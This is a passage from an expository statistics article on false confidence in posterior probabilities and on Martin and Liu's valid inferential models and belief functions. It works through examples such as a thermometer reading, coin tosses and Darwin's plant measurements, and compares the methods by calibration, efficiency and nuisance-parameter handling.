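They respond that nobody would ask about this assertion, since nobody knows that the true length is 1, and they argue that it is enough to be calibrated for the question at hand. Other statisticians have similarly dismissed the theorem because its proof only produces complements of tiny sets, which are huge and so naturally get a high probability.

The thermometer example shows how strong this objection is. The table gives the minimum flat-prior probability of the false assertion "θ is further than h from its true value" and how often that probability reaches 0.95.

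| Distance h, in standard errors | Lowest probability after any reading | Readings with probability of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.960 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.920 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 0.803 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.617 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.317 | 1% |

Validity fails for every h. For example, when the minimum probability is 0.617, probabilities at least that high should occur in at most 38% of readings, but they occur in all of them. But someone who acts only on probabilities of 0.95 or more has a problem only if h is below about 0.4 standard errors. So for a single normal mean, the worst cases do involve narrow ranges.

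Whether a range is narrow depends on the size of the measurement error, though. If the thermometer's errors had a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the assertion in the second row would be "the temperature is not within 1 degree of freezing". Someone could easily want to know whether that is true, and the posterior would give it a probability of at least 0.920 even if the water were exactly at freezing point. The satellite problem that prompted the theorem is a case of this kind.

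Martin also rejects the premise that a set's size should matter, since a small set can contain the truth while a large one misses it. He quotes Fisher's 1930 observation that the likelihood ranks parameter values without involving any measure of size. Size enters only when someone multiplies the likelihood by a prior density and integrates. That explains where the effect comes from, but a Bayesian with good reason to spread prior probability evenly can accept the explanation and keep the posterior. In 2019 Martin raised the more practical problem that a user doesn't know which assertions are unsafe. Balch and colleagues likewise conclude that one must check case by case whether the assertions of interest are unsafe.

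Lee and Lee also use small sets to argue against consonant beliefs. They prove a "null belief theorem", which states that for any true θ and any probability below 1, some interval around θ gets a consonant belief of exactly 0 with at least that probability. In the thermometer model, the true assertion "θ is within 0.1 of its true value" has belief 0 in 92% of readings. Giving zero belief to a true assertion is not equivalent to giving high probability to a false one, because the true assertion can still have high plausibility, whereas a probability of 0.92 for a false assertion leaves only 0.08 for its negation. Still, the theorem counts against consonant beliefs for anyone who thinks narrow ranges matter.

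### Complements of convex sets

A better answer to the triviality objection is to identify affected assertions that are not complements of tiny sets. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, does this for normal data X with an unknown mean vector θ, known covariance and a flat prior. The posterior is then normal and centred on X. Most models behave approximately like this in large samples, so Martin expects the result to carry over.

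A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as a disc or a quadrant does. Let G be a convex set that includes its boundary and is not a half-space, and suppose the true θ lies on that boundary. The assertion "θ lies outside G" is then false, but Martin proves that, for every α, its posterior probability reaches 1 − α in more than a fraction α of samples.

The proof is easiest to see in the plane. Because G is convex, some straight line through θ has all of G on one side. Let F be the half-plane on the other side. The posterior probability of F is Φ(Z), where Z is how far X lies from θ in the direction of F, in standard errors. Over repeated samples Z is standard normal, so Φ(Z) is uniform and reaches 1 − α in exactly a fraction α of samples. The region outside G contains all of F and also the gap between the line and G. The posterior always puts some probability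 on this gap, so "θ lies outside G" has a higher probability than F in every sample, and that probability reaches 1 − α in more than the fraction α of samples that calibration allows.

The proof doesn't require G to be convex. It needs only a line that touches G at θ and has all of G on one side, with some area on that side outside G. The size of G doesn't matter. For a realistic example, suppose two treatments have unknown effects, and G is the quadrant in which neither effect is positive, which has infinite area. If both effects are exactly zero, the assertion "at least one treatment works" is false. Its flat-prior probability is one minus the product of two independent uniform variables, and it reaches 0.95 in 20% of studies. With ten such treatments, it reaches 0.95 in 99.9% of studies.

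Martin's first example concerns the length of a two-dimensional mean, with independent errors of variance 1. If the true length is 1, the assertion "the length is greater than 1" is false, and G is the disc of radius 1 around the origin. The assertion's posterior probability is above 0.6 in every sample. It is lowest when X is exactly at the origin, where it equals exp(−1/2), or 0.607. It reaches 0.95 in about 17% of samples. This happens because random error in two directions tends to make a vector longer. The squared length of X averages 3 when the true squared length is 1, and the posterior mean of the squared length is 2 more than the observed value. The effect fades when the vector is long compared with the error. At a true length of 10, the disc's edge is almost straight, and the posterior probability of "the length is greater than 10" reaches 0.95 in only about 6% of samples.

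The second example, which Martin takes from Donald Fraser, is a single normal mean that cannot be negative. The false assertion is that θ exceeds its true value θ₀. Martin reports that the flat-prior posterior gives this assertion probability 1 in half of all samples. That figure looks wrong as a literal probability, since the posterior probability is

> Φ(x − θ₀) / Φ(x),

which is below 1 whenever θ₀ is positive. The direction of the error is right, however. Without the lower bound, the probability would be the numerator alone, which is calibrated. Dividing by Φ(x) raises it in every sample, most of all when θ₀ is close to the bound. If θ₀ is 0.1, it reaches 0.95 in 33% of samples.

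### Safe assertions and an open conjecture

One-sided assertions about linear functions of the parameters are safe in many standard models. Martin (2023), in *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens*, proves this for models in which shifting, rescaling or similarly transforming the data corresponds to transforming the parameter in the same way. For a normal mean vector, the safe assertions include "the first effect is at most 2" and "the first treatment works better than the second". Over repeated samples, the posterior probability of such an assertion is uniformly distributed if the truth lies on the assertion's boundary, and high probabilities are rarer if the assertion is false by a wider margin. Safety also depends on the parameter's range. In the bounded mean example, "θ exceeds θ₀" is linear and one-sided, but it is not safe because θ cannot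 be negative.

Convex assertions are also safe in the flat-prior normal model. If a convex assertion is false, a straight line can separate it from the true θ, so the assertion lies within the half-plane on the far side. Its probability is therefore at most the half-plane's probability, which is calibrated. For example, "all ten treatments work" is safe, but "at least one treatment works" is not.

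This matters for Martin's conjecture in the 2024 paper that all non-linear hypotheses have at least mild false confidence. The conjecture is too broad for individual assertions, because "the length is at most 1" is non-linear but describes a disc, so it is safe whenever it is false. A weaker version, in which either a non-linear assertion or its negation is always unsafe, may hold, but nobody has proved it. Martin also expects trouble when the truth is close to the boundary of G but not on it, and the 2025 review describes the cause of false confidence as an open question. Carmichael and Williams reach a view similar to Martin's from examples, the most extreme of which involve non-linear functions of several parameters, such as products and ratios.

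### Calibration averaged over a prior

A Bayesian can accept all of this and reply that it is the wrong test. The posterior is calibrated if we average over parameter values as well as data. Suppose that nature draws θ from the prior and then draws the data from the model. In this setting the posterior probability of A is simply the conditional probability that A is true given the data. Among all the cases in which it equals 0.95, A is true in 95%. Taking all the cases in which it is at least 1 − α, A is false in at most a fraction α of them, so

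> P{A is false and Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α} ≤ α,

where P now covers the draw of θ too. The bound holds even if the analyst chooses A after seeing the data, which makes it stronger in that respect than validity for each assertion separately.

This is consistent with the theorem. If the prior for the temperature θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the assertion "θ lies outside −0.1 to 0.1" is false for only 0.8% of temperatures drawn from it. Whenever the assertion is false, the posterior still gives it a probability of about 0.92 or more. These errors are rare on average because the assertion is rarely false, but validity concerns how often they occur when it is false.

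The averaging argument requires true values to occur with the frequencies stated in the prior. A factory with long records might know these frequencies for the defect rates of its batches. Balch and colleagues accept that a posterior based on such a prior may describe chance variation, a case the theorem does not address. If the prior is imperfect, but no range of parameter values occurs more than c times as often as it implies, the bound becomes cα. For one fixed temperature, however, all the frequency is at a single point, so no finite c meets this condition.

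A default prior does not supply these frequencies, because analysts use it when they have none. A flat prior over the whole line has infinite total weight, so it isn't a probability distribution and nobody could draw a temperature from it. One could use a very wide normal distribution instead, but then the guarantee would be an average over temperatures mostly thousands of degrees from zero, so it would give little assurance about an ordinary temperature.

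Martin's 2019 paper presents this as a liability of diffuse priors. Averaged over the prior and the data, the posterior probability of A equals its prior probability. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/α times its average with probability at most α, so

> P{Bel(A) > prior probability of A / α} ≤ α.

A diffuse prior gives almost every bounded range a tiny prior probability. Martin concludes that the posterior probability that the parameter lies in such a range is then unlikely to become large, even if it does lie there.

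That last step is not justified, because the inequality averages over data sets that nearly all come from cases in which A is false. Suppose the prior has standard deviation 1,000 and A is "θ is between −5 and 5", with prior probability 0.004. If θ is in fact 0, a reading will almost certainly be close to 0 and the posterior probability of A will be close to 1. Learning fails instead for the reason given in step 1 of the proof, which is that no reading can give much probability to a range that is narrow compared with the measurement error.

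Martin is right on the wider point that default priors look neutral for each parameter but can be far from neutral for a combination of parameters. Any prior that treats ten treatment effects as independent, each equally likely to be positive or negative, gives "at least one is positive" a probability of 0.999 before there are any data. Someone who chose that prior to express ignorance has no reason to accept this probability, although someone who believes the prior should.

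Martin's *An imprecise-probabilistic characterization of frequentist statistical inference* (2021) identifies two ways to avoid false confidence: restrict the collection of assertions, or give up additivity. Raner cites the theorem to argue that anyone who wants calibration for arbitrary assertions must give up additivity. That is correct for a continuous parameter with no prior information and no positive probability on any single value. But giving up additivity doesn't guarantee calibration, as Dempster's belief function for the coin shows, so a non-additive method still needs its own proof.

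## The proof that some belief functions can

Jianchun Zhang and Chuanhai Liu, later joined by Ryan Martin, made Dempster's belief functions calibrated by guessing the measurement error instead of the quantity being measured. Once we have a thermometer's reading, a guess at its error gives us a guess at the temperature. We know the distribution of the errors, so we can calculate how often any method of guessing them succeeds.

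### Weak beliefs

The auxiliary variable actually took some value u*. Fisher's and Dempster's methods in effect predict u* with one fresh draw U. Martin and colleagues replace U with a set S(U) that contains it. A larger set falls wholly inside an assertion no more often, so belief in each assertion goes down or stays the same. They call the result a weak belief.

In their example for a normal mean, U is uniform between 0 and 1, and the error is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability U. The set around U runs from U − ωU to U + ω(1 − U), where ω, between 0 and 1, controls the weakening. The set contains only U at ω = 0, which gives Dempster's belief function, and covers the whole range from 0 to 1 at ω = 1, which gives the vacuous belief function. After a reading of 1, belief that θ is above 0 is 0.841 at ω = 0, 0.788 at 0.25, 0.683 at 0.5 and 0.365 at 0.75.

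To decide how much weakening is enough, let Q(u) be the probability that the random set misses the value u. Martin and colleagues call the set credible at level α if

> P{Q(u*) ≥ 1 − α} ≤ α,

where P refers to the draw of u*. Values near 0 or 1, which correspond to large errors, are hard to hit, and credibility limits how often such hard targets may occur. With ω = 0.25, the set misses with probability 0.95 or more for 7.5% of the values of u*, so it is not credible at the 0.05 level. With ω = 0.5 the figure is exactly 5%, and the match is equally exact at every other α. Half is therefore the least weakening that works, and it gives the interval that Zhang and Liu recommended.

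Enlarging the sets only as far as credibility requires gives what Martin and colleagues call maximal belief. In harder problems they have no formula for the right ω, so they use an algorithm that simulates draws and adjusts ω until the set is just credible at the chosen level α. The guarantee then applies only to that α.

### Associate, predict, combine

Martin and Liu turned the idea into a general three-step recipe and required the condition on the random set to hold at every α.

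1. Associate: write the model as X = a(θ, U), where U has a known distribution. For the observed x and each possible u, find the values of θ that solve x = a(θ, u).
2. Predict: choose a random set S for guessing u*, using only the known distribution of U.
3. Combine: for each draw of S, collect every θ that solves the equation for some u in S. Belief in an assertion is the probability that this collection falls wholly inside it.

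Their default choice for S is the set of all values closer to 0.5 than a fresh uniform draw is. For the thermometer, this is the set of errors between −|Z| and |Z|, so the recipe again gives the interval from 1 − |Z| to 1 + |Z|. S excludes u with probability |2u − 1|, which is uniform when u is, so Q(u*) reaches 1 − α with probability exactly α.

Validity follows in three steps. Suppose that A is false and that the data came from the true θ and some u*.

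1. Belief in A is at most the belief in the largest false assertion, "θ is anything but its true value".
2. The belief in that largest assertion is the probability that the random set for θ misses the true θ. This set contains the true θ whenever S contains u*, so the probability is at most Q(u*).
3. Over repeated samples, u* is a draw from its known distribution. By the condition on S, Q(u*) reaches 1 − α with probability at most α, so belief in A does too.

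The proof does not depend on the value of θ, the form of A or the sample size. Step 1 covers all false assertions at once, so it also proves strong validity. Fisher's fiducial distribution does not meet the proof's condition, because a single draw from a continuous distribution misses u* with probability 1, so Q(u*) is always 1.

The theorem assumes that the random set for θ is never empty. If θ cannot be negative and the thermometer shows −1, the interval from −1 − |Z| to −1 + |Z| contains no possible temperature in 68% of draws. Martin and Liu set such cases aside and refer to work by Ermini Leaf and Liu, who stretch the set when it contains no possible value.

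Martin and Liu also apply the default set to a Poisson count of 5. A mean of 5 then has plausibility 1, whereas Dempster's contour gives it 0.175. They argue that no threshold should rule out a mean of 5 when the count was 5. Their 90% interval runs from 1.97 to 10.51. Its coverage is at least 90% for every mean and higher for some, as with all exact intervals for counts.

### Nested random sets

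The recipe leaves the choice of random set open, and Martin and Liu prove that nested sets always work if their probabilities follow those of U. In the thermometer example, the random set of errors stays within −1.96 to 1.96 in 95% of draws, so it misses the actual error with probability 0.95 or more only when that error lies outside this range, which happens in 5% of readings. The same reasoning applies to any nested family, because the smallest member with probability 1 − α takes the place of the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. One can build such a family by ranking the possible values of u with any function and taking all values that rank below a random draw.

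Nesting isn't necessary, though. The weak belief with ω = 0.5 uses an interval of width one half that slides along the uniform scale. These intervals are not nested, but they satisfy the condition and give the thermometer the same contour as the symmetric set. However, they give less belief. After a reading of 1, "θ is between 0 and 2" has belief 0.683 with the symmetric set and only 0.365 with the sliding one. The sliding set reaches 0 in 32% of draws and 2 in a different 32%, so it extends beyond the range from 0 to 2 in 63% of draws, whereas the symmetric set reaches both ends in the same 32% of draws.

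This comparison generalises. Any random set overlaps the negation of an assertion at least as often as it contains any single point of that negation. If some value has plausibility 1, the consonant belief function with the same contour has the smallest overlap this allows, so it gives every assertion at least as much belief as the original does. It is also just as well calibrated, since strong validity depends only on the contour. Martin and Liu proved a version for one assertion at a time in 2013, showing that for any random set there is a nested one that gives the assertion at least as much belief after every possible data set. Martin cites a later theorem from their 2015 book that only nested sets are admissible. A set is admissible if no other choice does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere.

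Martin and Liu also show that a valid random set never gives an assertion more belief than its fiducial probability. After a reading of 1, "θ is above 0" can therefore get a belief of at most 0.841, and a one-sided random set reaches that limit. If the set of errors is everything below a draw Z, then the set for θ is everything above 1 − Z, which lies above 0 in 84.1% of draws. But this set has no upper bound, so it never falls inside "θ is below 2", or below any other value, and all those assertions get belief 0.

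In 2013 Martin and Liu thought it desirable to choose a different random set for each assertion. Using the mirror-image set for "θ is below 0" gives that assertion belief 0.159. This and the 0.841 for "θ is above 0" are the flat-prior probabilities again. Each belief is valid by itself, but together they have the flat prior's problem when the direction is chosen after seeing the reading. The beliefs can also be inconsistent. If the analyst keeps the symmetric set for "θ is not 0", that assertion has belief 0.683, less than the 0.841 for "θ is above 0", even though θ being above 0 implies that it is not 0. Martin (2022), in *Comments on “Demystifying inferential models”*, argues that the guarantees come from using one fixed random set and are lost if the set is changed to suit the assertion. A fixed set is the right choice for anyone who wants protection when questions are chosen after seeing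 the data.

### Ranking parameter values by likelihood

In the 2025 review, Martin lists three obstacles to using the three-step recipe. The model does not determine the equation X = a(θ, U), efficient inference usually requires work to reduce U to fewer dimensions, and nobody has found a generally optimal random set. The present version of the theory, which Martin calls possibilistic after a branch of mathematics that studies consonant measures, does without U. It starts from the ratio that Shafer used,

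> R(x, θ) = L(θ) / max L,

but uses it only to rank parameter values by how well they fit the data. The contour is then

> pl(θ) = Pθ{R(X, θ) ≤ R(x, θ)}.

This is the probability of getting data that fit θ no better than the actual data do, if θ were the true value. At the best-fitting value the ratio is 1, its maximum, so the plausibility there is also 1. The plausibility of an assertion is again the highest contour value among the values of θ it includes.

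For the thermometer, R falls as the distance between reading and temperature grows. The contour at θ is therefore the probability of a reading at least |x − θ| away from θ, which is 2(1 − Φ(|x − θ|)), the same as from the random interval. For the example of seven successes in ten trials, the table lists the ratio at θ = 0.5 for each possible count and the resulting plausibility.

| Successes in ten | Chance if θ = 0.5 | Ratio R at 0.5 | Plausibility of 0.5 |
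|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.246 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.410 | 0.818 | 0.754 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.234 | 0.439 | 0.344 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.088 | 0.146 | 0.109 |
| 1 or 9 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| 0 or 10 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Each plausibility is the sum of the chances in its row and all rows below it. After seven successes, the counts that fit a fair coin no better than seven does are 0 to 3 and 7 to 10, which have a total probability of 352/1024, or 0.344. Belief in "θ is not 0.5" is therefore 0.656, compared with 0.883 under Dempster's method and 0.561 under Shafer's. If the coin is fair, belief in that assertion reaches 0.95 in 2.1% of samples. The rate is below 5% because ten tosses have few possible outcomes. For any value the belief can take, the rate is exactly one minus that value. For example, belief reaches 0.891 in 10.9% of samples.

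The likelihood ranking and the default random set can disagree when θ is not 0.5. At θ = 0.49, the default set for a single uniform variable doubles the probability of seven or more successes and gives a plausibility of 0.312. The likelihood ranking gives 0.218 because it no longer includes the probability of three successes, which fit 0.49 better than seven do. Both contours are strongly valid, but the ranking gives the sharper result here.

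The second step also fixes Shafer's method when there are many parameters. Suppose ten thermometers are in ten rooms, and the squared differences between readings and true temperatures add up to 10, a typical total for ten errors of variance 1. The ratio R is then exp(−5), or 0.007, so Shafer's contour makes the true temperatures look almost impossible. The new contour gives them 0.440, the probability that ten errors would produce a total of 10 or more. The second step changes the contour's scale while keeping the order in which the data rank the possible temperatures.

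### Strong validity in one step and validity in two lines

The proof of strong validity is short. Fix the true value θ and let G(r) be the probability that R(X, θ) is at most r. The contour at the true value is G(R(X, θ)). The values of r with G(r) ≤ α form the bottom end of the scale, and R(X, θ) falls in that bottom end with probability at most α. Hence

> Pθ{pl(θ) ≤ α} ≤ α, for every θ and every α.

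This is the probability integral transform, the standard result that applying a continuous variable's own distribution function to it gives a uniform variable. For a continuous variable, the probability is exactly α.

Validity for every assertion takes two more lines:

If A is true, it contains θ, so the plausibility of A is at least pl(θ). A can therefore have plausibility α or less only if pl(θ) ≤ α, which happens with probability at most α.

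Belief in a false assertion is one minus the plausibility of its true negation, so it reaches 1 − α just as rarely as the plausibility of a true assertion falls to α. The proof depends on taking the maximum over A instead of adding up density.

The consonant belief function rarely assigns high belief to the false assertions on which the flat prior failed. If θ is 0, the consonant belief in "θ lies outside −0.1 to 0.1" is zero whenever the reading falls between −0.1 and 0.1. It reaches 0.95 only if the reading is at least 2.06 from 0, which happens in about 4% of readings, compared with 33% for the flat-prior probability. For two treatments with no effect, the consonant belief in "at least one treatment works" reaches 0.95 in 2% of studies, compared with 20% for the flat-prior probability.

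The proof would give a strongly valid contour for any function R that ranks parameter values against data, not just a likelihood ratio, as long as each data set leaves some value with plausibility 1. Martin prefers the likelihood ratio because it makes full use of the information in the model and the data. A poor ranking makes the contour less informative, but it stays calibrated. The proof does depend on the model, which supplies the probability Pθ, and on calculating that probability accurately.

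### Other definitions of calibration

Denœux and Li's review, *Frequency-Calibrated Belief Functions*, was the first to bring together the independently developed belief-function methods that aim at long-run frequency properties. These include Martin and Liu's validity and two other definitions, neither of which gives the same guarantee as validity.

Denœux proposed one of them in 2006 for predicting a future observation Y. Someone who knew θ could use the true distribution of Y as their belief function. Someone who has only data x should commit to less, so belief in any event should not exceed the event's true probability. As *Frequency-Calibrated Belief Functions* explains, only the vacuous belief function can promise this for all samples. Denœux therefore asks for it in most samples:

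> Pθ{Bel(B) ≤ probability that Y falls in B, for every B} ≥ 1 − α, for every θ.

A belief function with this property is a predictive belief function at confidence level 1 − α. One way to build it is to find a confidence set for θ and use the prediction from each θ in the set. *Belief functions induced by random fuzzy sets* (2020) considers an urn of 100 balls, where 28 of 100 draws with replacement were black. Values of θ with a likelihood ratio of at least 0.147 form an approximate 95% confidence set, here 20 to 37 black balls. For the event that none of the next four draws is black, the belief is 0.63⁴, or 0.158, and the plausibility is 0.80⁴, or 0.410. The true probability lies between the two whenever the confidence set contains the true θ.

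Unlike validity, this definition fixes α beforehand and sets no limit on belief in 5% of samples, where it may be far too high. In the other 95%, its guarantee is stronger, because belief in every event is at most that event's true probability. Denœux's definition also compares belief with a true probability, whereas validity compares it with whether an assertion is true. *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Using Belief Functions* (2018) treats frequency calibration as one of three possible requirements for prediction, alongside agreement with Bayesian inference and approximation of the true distribution.

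Balch introduced the other definition, the confidence structure, in 2012. Suppose that a variable ω with a known distribution determines a set Γ(ω, x) of parameter values for each data set x. In Cuzzolin's summary, the random set is a confidence structure if

> Pθ{θ lies in Γ(ω, X) for some ω in K} ≥ P(K), for every set K of values of ω and every θ.

If K has probability 0.9, for example, the union of the corresponding sets of parameter values must contain the true value in at least 90% of samples. Researchers have built such structures from confidence distributions, p-values and pivots, which are functions of the data and parameter with a known distribution.

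Cuzzolin concludes that every set of parameter values is then a confidence set, and that its belief measures the confidence in it. This needs a qualification, as the thermometer example shows. Let ω be the error and let Γ(ω, x) be the single temperature x − ω. For any fixed set K of errors, the merged set contains the true temperature exactly when the actual error is in K, so its coverage is P(K). The fiducial distribution is therefore a confidence structure, although it gives some false assertions high belief after every reading. This is possible because the coverage guarantee requires K to stay the same from sample to sample, and K changes with the data when the assertion is fixed instead. If the sets Γ are nested in the same order for every data set, the guarantee also holds for fixed assertions, and the confidence structure is strongly valid.

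### Confidence regions as the output of valid models

The argument also works in reverse. Suppose that a statistician has a confidence region for every level 1 − α, each with its stated coverage, and that the regions shrink as α grows but always share at least one point. *An imprecise-probabilistic characterization of frequentist statistical inference* defines the contour at θ as the largest α for which the region still contains θ. This number is the p-value for testing that single value. Coverage means that the p-value at the true θ is α or less in at most a fraction α of samples, and the two-line proof then gives validity for every assertion. The belief in the 95% region is 0.95. Martin concludes that the coverage property justifies calling the values in a 95% confidence interval together sufficiently believable, as well as individually plausible.

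In *A mathematical characterization of confidence as valid belief*, Martin (2017) proves a stronger result for confidence regions about any feature of θ, such as one coordinate or a ratio. For every nested family of regions with the stated coverage, there is a valid inferential model whose regions lie inside the given ones at every level. The two sets of regions are the same if the original coverage is exact.

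The construction starts from the regions. For each candidate value of θ, it takes the values of u that would produce data whose region contains the feature of that θ. These sets are nested as α varies, so they can serve as the random set in the three-step recipe. This gives each candidate its own valid model, from which the construction keeps only that candidate's plausibility. Together, these plausibilities form a single contour, which is valid because its value at the true θ comes from a valid model.

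Suppose a laboratory makes all its thermometer intervals 25% too wide, reporting x ± 2.45 as a 95% interval. The actual coverage is 98.6%. The construction recomputes the contour from the true probabilities of the errors and returns x ± 1.96. It tightens a method whose intervals are unnecessarily wide and leaves one with exact coverage unchanged.

The theorem requires the association to be compatible with the regions, which in practice fails mainly when the parameter has constraints, as with a mean that cannot be negative. A similar theorem for tests lets one read their p-values as plausibilities. Martin infers that random sets are in effect the only way to get procedures with guaranteed error rates, since any such procedure has a random-set counterpart that does at least as well. This is correct for exact guarantees, but the theorem does not apply to the many everyday intervals that only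 approach their stated coverage in large samples, such as the usual normal approximation for a proportion. And since the class of random-set procedures includes every exact procedure, belonging to it is no evidence that a procedure is good.

### The objection that this only renames p-values

The thermometer's contour is the ordinary two-sided p-value, and the coin's is an exact likelihood ratio p-value. The plausibility of a set of values is the largest p-value in the set, so a sceptic can reasonably ask what the belief function adds besides new names.

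Yifan Cui and Jan Hannig made a version of this point in a 2022 paper. By Martin's account, they see inferential models as confidence curves that come from fiducial distributions. A confidence curve plots the confidence level at which each parameter value enters the confidence region, which is one minus the contour. Martin replies that the curve contains no more information than the confidence regions, and that its theory has no rule for turning a statement about θ into one about a function of θ. The obvious rule, which treats the curve as a probability distribution and integrates, breaks the guarantee.

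*An imprecise-probabilistic characterization of frequentist statistical inference* gives an example about the ratio of two normal means, each measured once with variance 1. The true means are 1 and 0.1, so the ratio is 10 and the assertion "the ratio is at most 9" is false. In Martin's simulation, the probability distribution that fits the joint confidence regions almost always gave this assertion a probability close to 1. If the readings equal the true means, for example, the probability is about 0.95. For the same readings, the consonant belief function built from the same regions gives the assertion a belief of 0, because a ratio of 10 fits the readings perfectly and so has plausibility 1. With errors this large, the readings give very little information about the ratio, and only the belief function reflects this.

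Martin's review gives two more replies. First, scientists use p-values for isolated tests, whereas strong validity covers every assertion at once, including those an adversary picks after seeing the data. Second, the general theory matches familiar p-values only when there is no prior information, and it gives different numbers when there is partial prior information.

Parts of this predate belief functions. Projecting a joint confidence region onto a feature of interest is an old technique, and Martin acknowledges that the consonant rule reproduces it. A careful user of p-values would also test a set of values by its largest p-value. So the sceptic is right that no individual number is new. The theory contributes a rule for combining the numbers and a proof that following it always preserves the guarantee. It has also led to some new methods. Martin combined the construction with a recent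 technique by Larry Wasserman and colleagues to test how many components a mixture distribution has and whether an unknown density is monotone. Martin knew of no earlier test of monotonicity with a proven error rate.

The belief function also measures how strongly the data support an assertion, which a single p-value does not. After a thermometer reading of 2.5, the p-value for θ = 0 is 0.012. The belief in "θ is above 0" is 0.988, but it falls to 0.866 for "θ is above 1", 0.383 for "θ is above 2" and 0 for "θ is above 2.5", although all these assertions have plausibility 1. The reading is therefore strong evidence of a temperature above freezing but weak evidence of one more than two degrees above it. People often miss this difference when they take a small p-value as proof of whatever effect they had in mind.

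Cui and Hannig objected to that pattern too. For a consonant belief function, either the belief is 0 or the plausibility is 1, so at most one of the two numbers is informative, and they thought the gap between them might be too large. Martin asks what it is too large compared with, since the assertion has no true probability for the two numbers to enclose. He points out that a likelihood ratio test cannot, at any level, reject a hypothesis that contains the best-fitting value, and a plausibility of 1 means the same thing. This answers the complaint about the form of the output, but another method with the same guarantee might still give more belief to the assertions people care about. The one-sided random set does so for "θ is above 0", but it gives less belief to every assertion in the other direction.

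## What the guarantee costs

### Less belief in one-sided assertions

The consonant belief function for the thermometer gives "θ is above 0" a belief of at least 0.95 only when the reading is at least 1.96. The one-sided random set does so when the reading is at least 1.645. If the true temperature is 2, readings that high occur with probability 0.516 and 0.639 respectively. The consonant belief function, whose guarantee covers every assertion, therefore misses about one in five of the detections that a method built for this one assertion would make.

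Martin, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Valid uncertainty quantification about the model in a linear regression setting*, prove that, among all valid random sets, the one-sided set tends to give the highest belief in this assertion when it is true. That belief equals one minus the p-value of the most powerful test. For "θ is not 0", they show that the best random set consists of intervals, formed by intersecting the best sets for the two directions. This result does not determine how to divide the error between the two sides. An analyst who assigns four fifths of it to the low side reaches a belief of 0.95 in "θ is above 0" at a reading of 1.75, but needs a reading of −2.33 to reach the same belief in "θ is below 0". The symmetric interval gives the best worst-case performance across the two directions.

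Raner compares valid contours without singling out an assertion. The comparison uses a penalty for each wrong value of θ, such as its squared distance from the truth. Raner defines a contour's Choquet risk as the largest penalty among the values with plausibility of at least α, averaged over α and over samples. For any penalty that grows steadily with distance, the thermometer's contour has the lowest risk of all valid contours that shift along with the reading, and no valid contour of any kind has a lower worst-case risk.

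The choice of penalty matters, though. If the penalty is the length of the plausibility interval, the risk is the expected area under the contour. This area is 1.60 for the thermometer's contour, 16 for the version with intervals ten times as wide, and infinite for the one-sided set, which never rules out a high temperature. But someone who only wants to know whether the temperature is above freezing doesn't care about length and should prefer the one-sided set.

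For other models, Martin and Williams (2024) give a large-sample result in *Asymptotic efficiency of inferential models and a possibilistic Bernstein–von Mises theorem*. They study the contour that ranks parameter values by likelihood, assuming independent observations from a smooth model in which the best-fitting value approaches the truth. As the sample grows, the contour approaches that of a normal distribution centred near the best-fitting value. The variance of that distribution is the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest variance an unbiased estimator can have. Under the classical Bernstein–von Mises theorem, Bayesian posteriors approach the same normal distribution, so both methods end up with the same 95% regions. Martin and Williams conclude that exact validity does not reduce efficiency when samples are large.

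In large samples, the guarantee no longer widens regions, but it still makes strong belief in one-sided assertions harder to reach. The limiting contour is the one from the thermometer example, whose 95% interval matches that of the flat-prior posterior. If the true mean lies two standard errors above 0, the chance of assigning at least 0.95 to the assertion that it is positive is 0.516 for belief based on the contour and 0.639 for the posterior, however large the sample.

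### Projection and nuisance parameters

Most models contain nuisance parameters, which affect the data but are not of interest. The simplest way to remove them from a contour is projection, which gives each value of the feature of interest the highest plausibility of any full parameter with that value. This is the usual consonant rule, so it preserves validity.

Intervals obtained by projection get wider as the number of parameters grows. Suppose independent readings with variance 1 measure several means, and we are interested in only one of them. The joint contour depends on the total squared distance, which has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each mean. Martin and Williams show that the projected contour keeps all those degrees of freedom. The table gives its 95% intervals, along with two alternatives.

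| Number of means | Half-width by projection | Actual coverage | Half-width with cubes | Chance that at least one ±1.96 interval misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 95% | 1.96 | 5% |
| 2 | 2.45 | 98.6% | 2.24 | 10% |
| 10 | 4.28 | 99.998% | 2.80 | 40% |

The half-width of 4.28 covers every weighted combination of the ten means, even one that an analyst picks because it looks most striking. For the combination with the largest error, an interval of ±4.28 misses in exactly 5% of samples. Few analysts need that much protection, and those interested only in single means can rank parameter values by the largest single error instead of the total squared error. This gives cubes instead of balls and a half-width of 2.80. Martin and colleagues prove a version of this for regression, where the aim is to find which coefficients differ from zero. Cubes are wasteful for the ten means taken together,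 since the 95% cube has nearly six times the volume of the 95% ball.

Profiling removes the nuisance parameters before calibration. For each value of the feature, it takes the highest likelihood ratio of any parameter with that value and calculates how often a ratio that low would occur. If that probability depends on the nuisance parameters, profiling uses the highest value. In the ten-mean example, this again gives ±1.96. According to Raner's summary of the large-sample theory, profiling generally gives a tighter contour than projection.

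Charles Darwin's measurements of cross-fertilised and self-fertilised plants show how profiling and projection differ in a small sample. The 15 height differences have a mean of 20.93 eighths of an inch, and their variance is unknown. Profiling gives a mean difference of zero a plausibility of 0.0497, the same as the p-value from Student's t-test. Projection from the joint contour for mean and variance gives it about 0.13. Raner simulated samples of this size and found that projection had 1.54 times the squared-error risk of profiling. For the mean of a gamma distribution with 20 observations, the ratio was about 1.3.

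The guarantee from profiling applies only to the feature that was profiled. An analyst who profiles ten means separately and reports the most surprising one again faces the 40% error rate in the table.

In the older construction with random sets, the aim is to guess as few auxiliary variables as possible. Martin and colleagues write the regression model as two equations, one linking the estimated coefficients to the true ones and the other linking the estimated error variance to the true one. They rearrange the first so that it contains the estimated variance but not the true one. The second equation then carries no information about the coefficients, so they drop it. This leaves a marginal inferential model, whose auxiliary variable has a Student t distribution.

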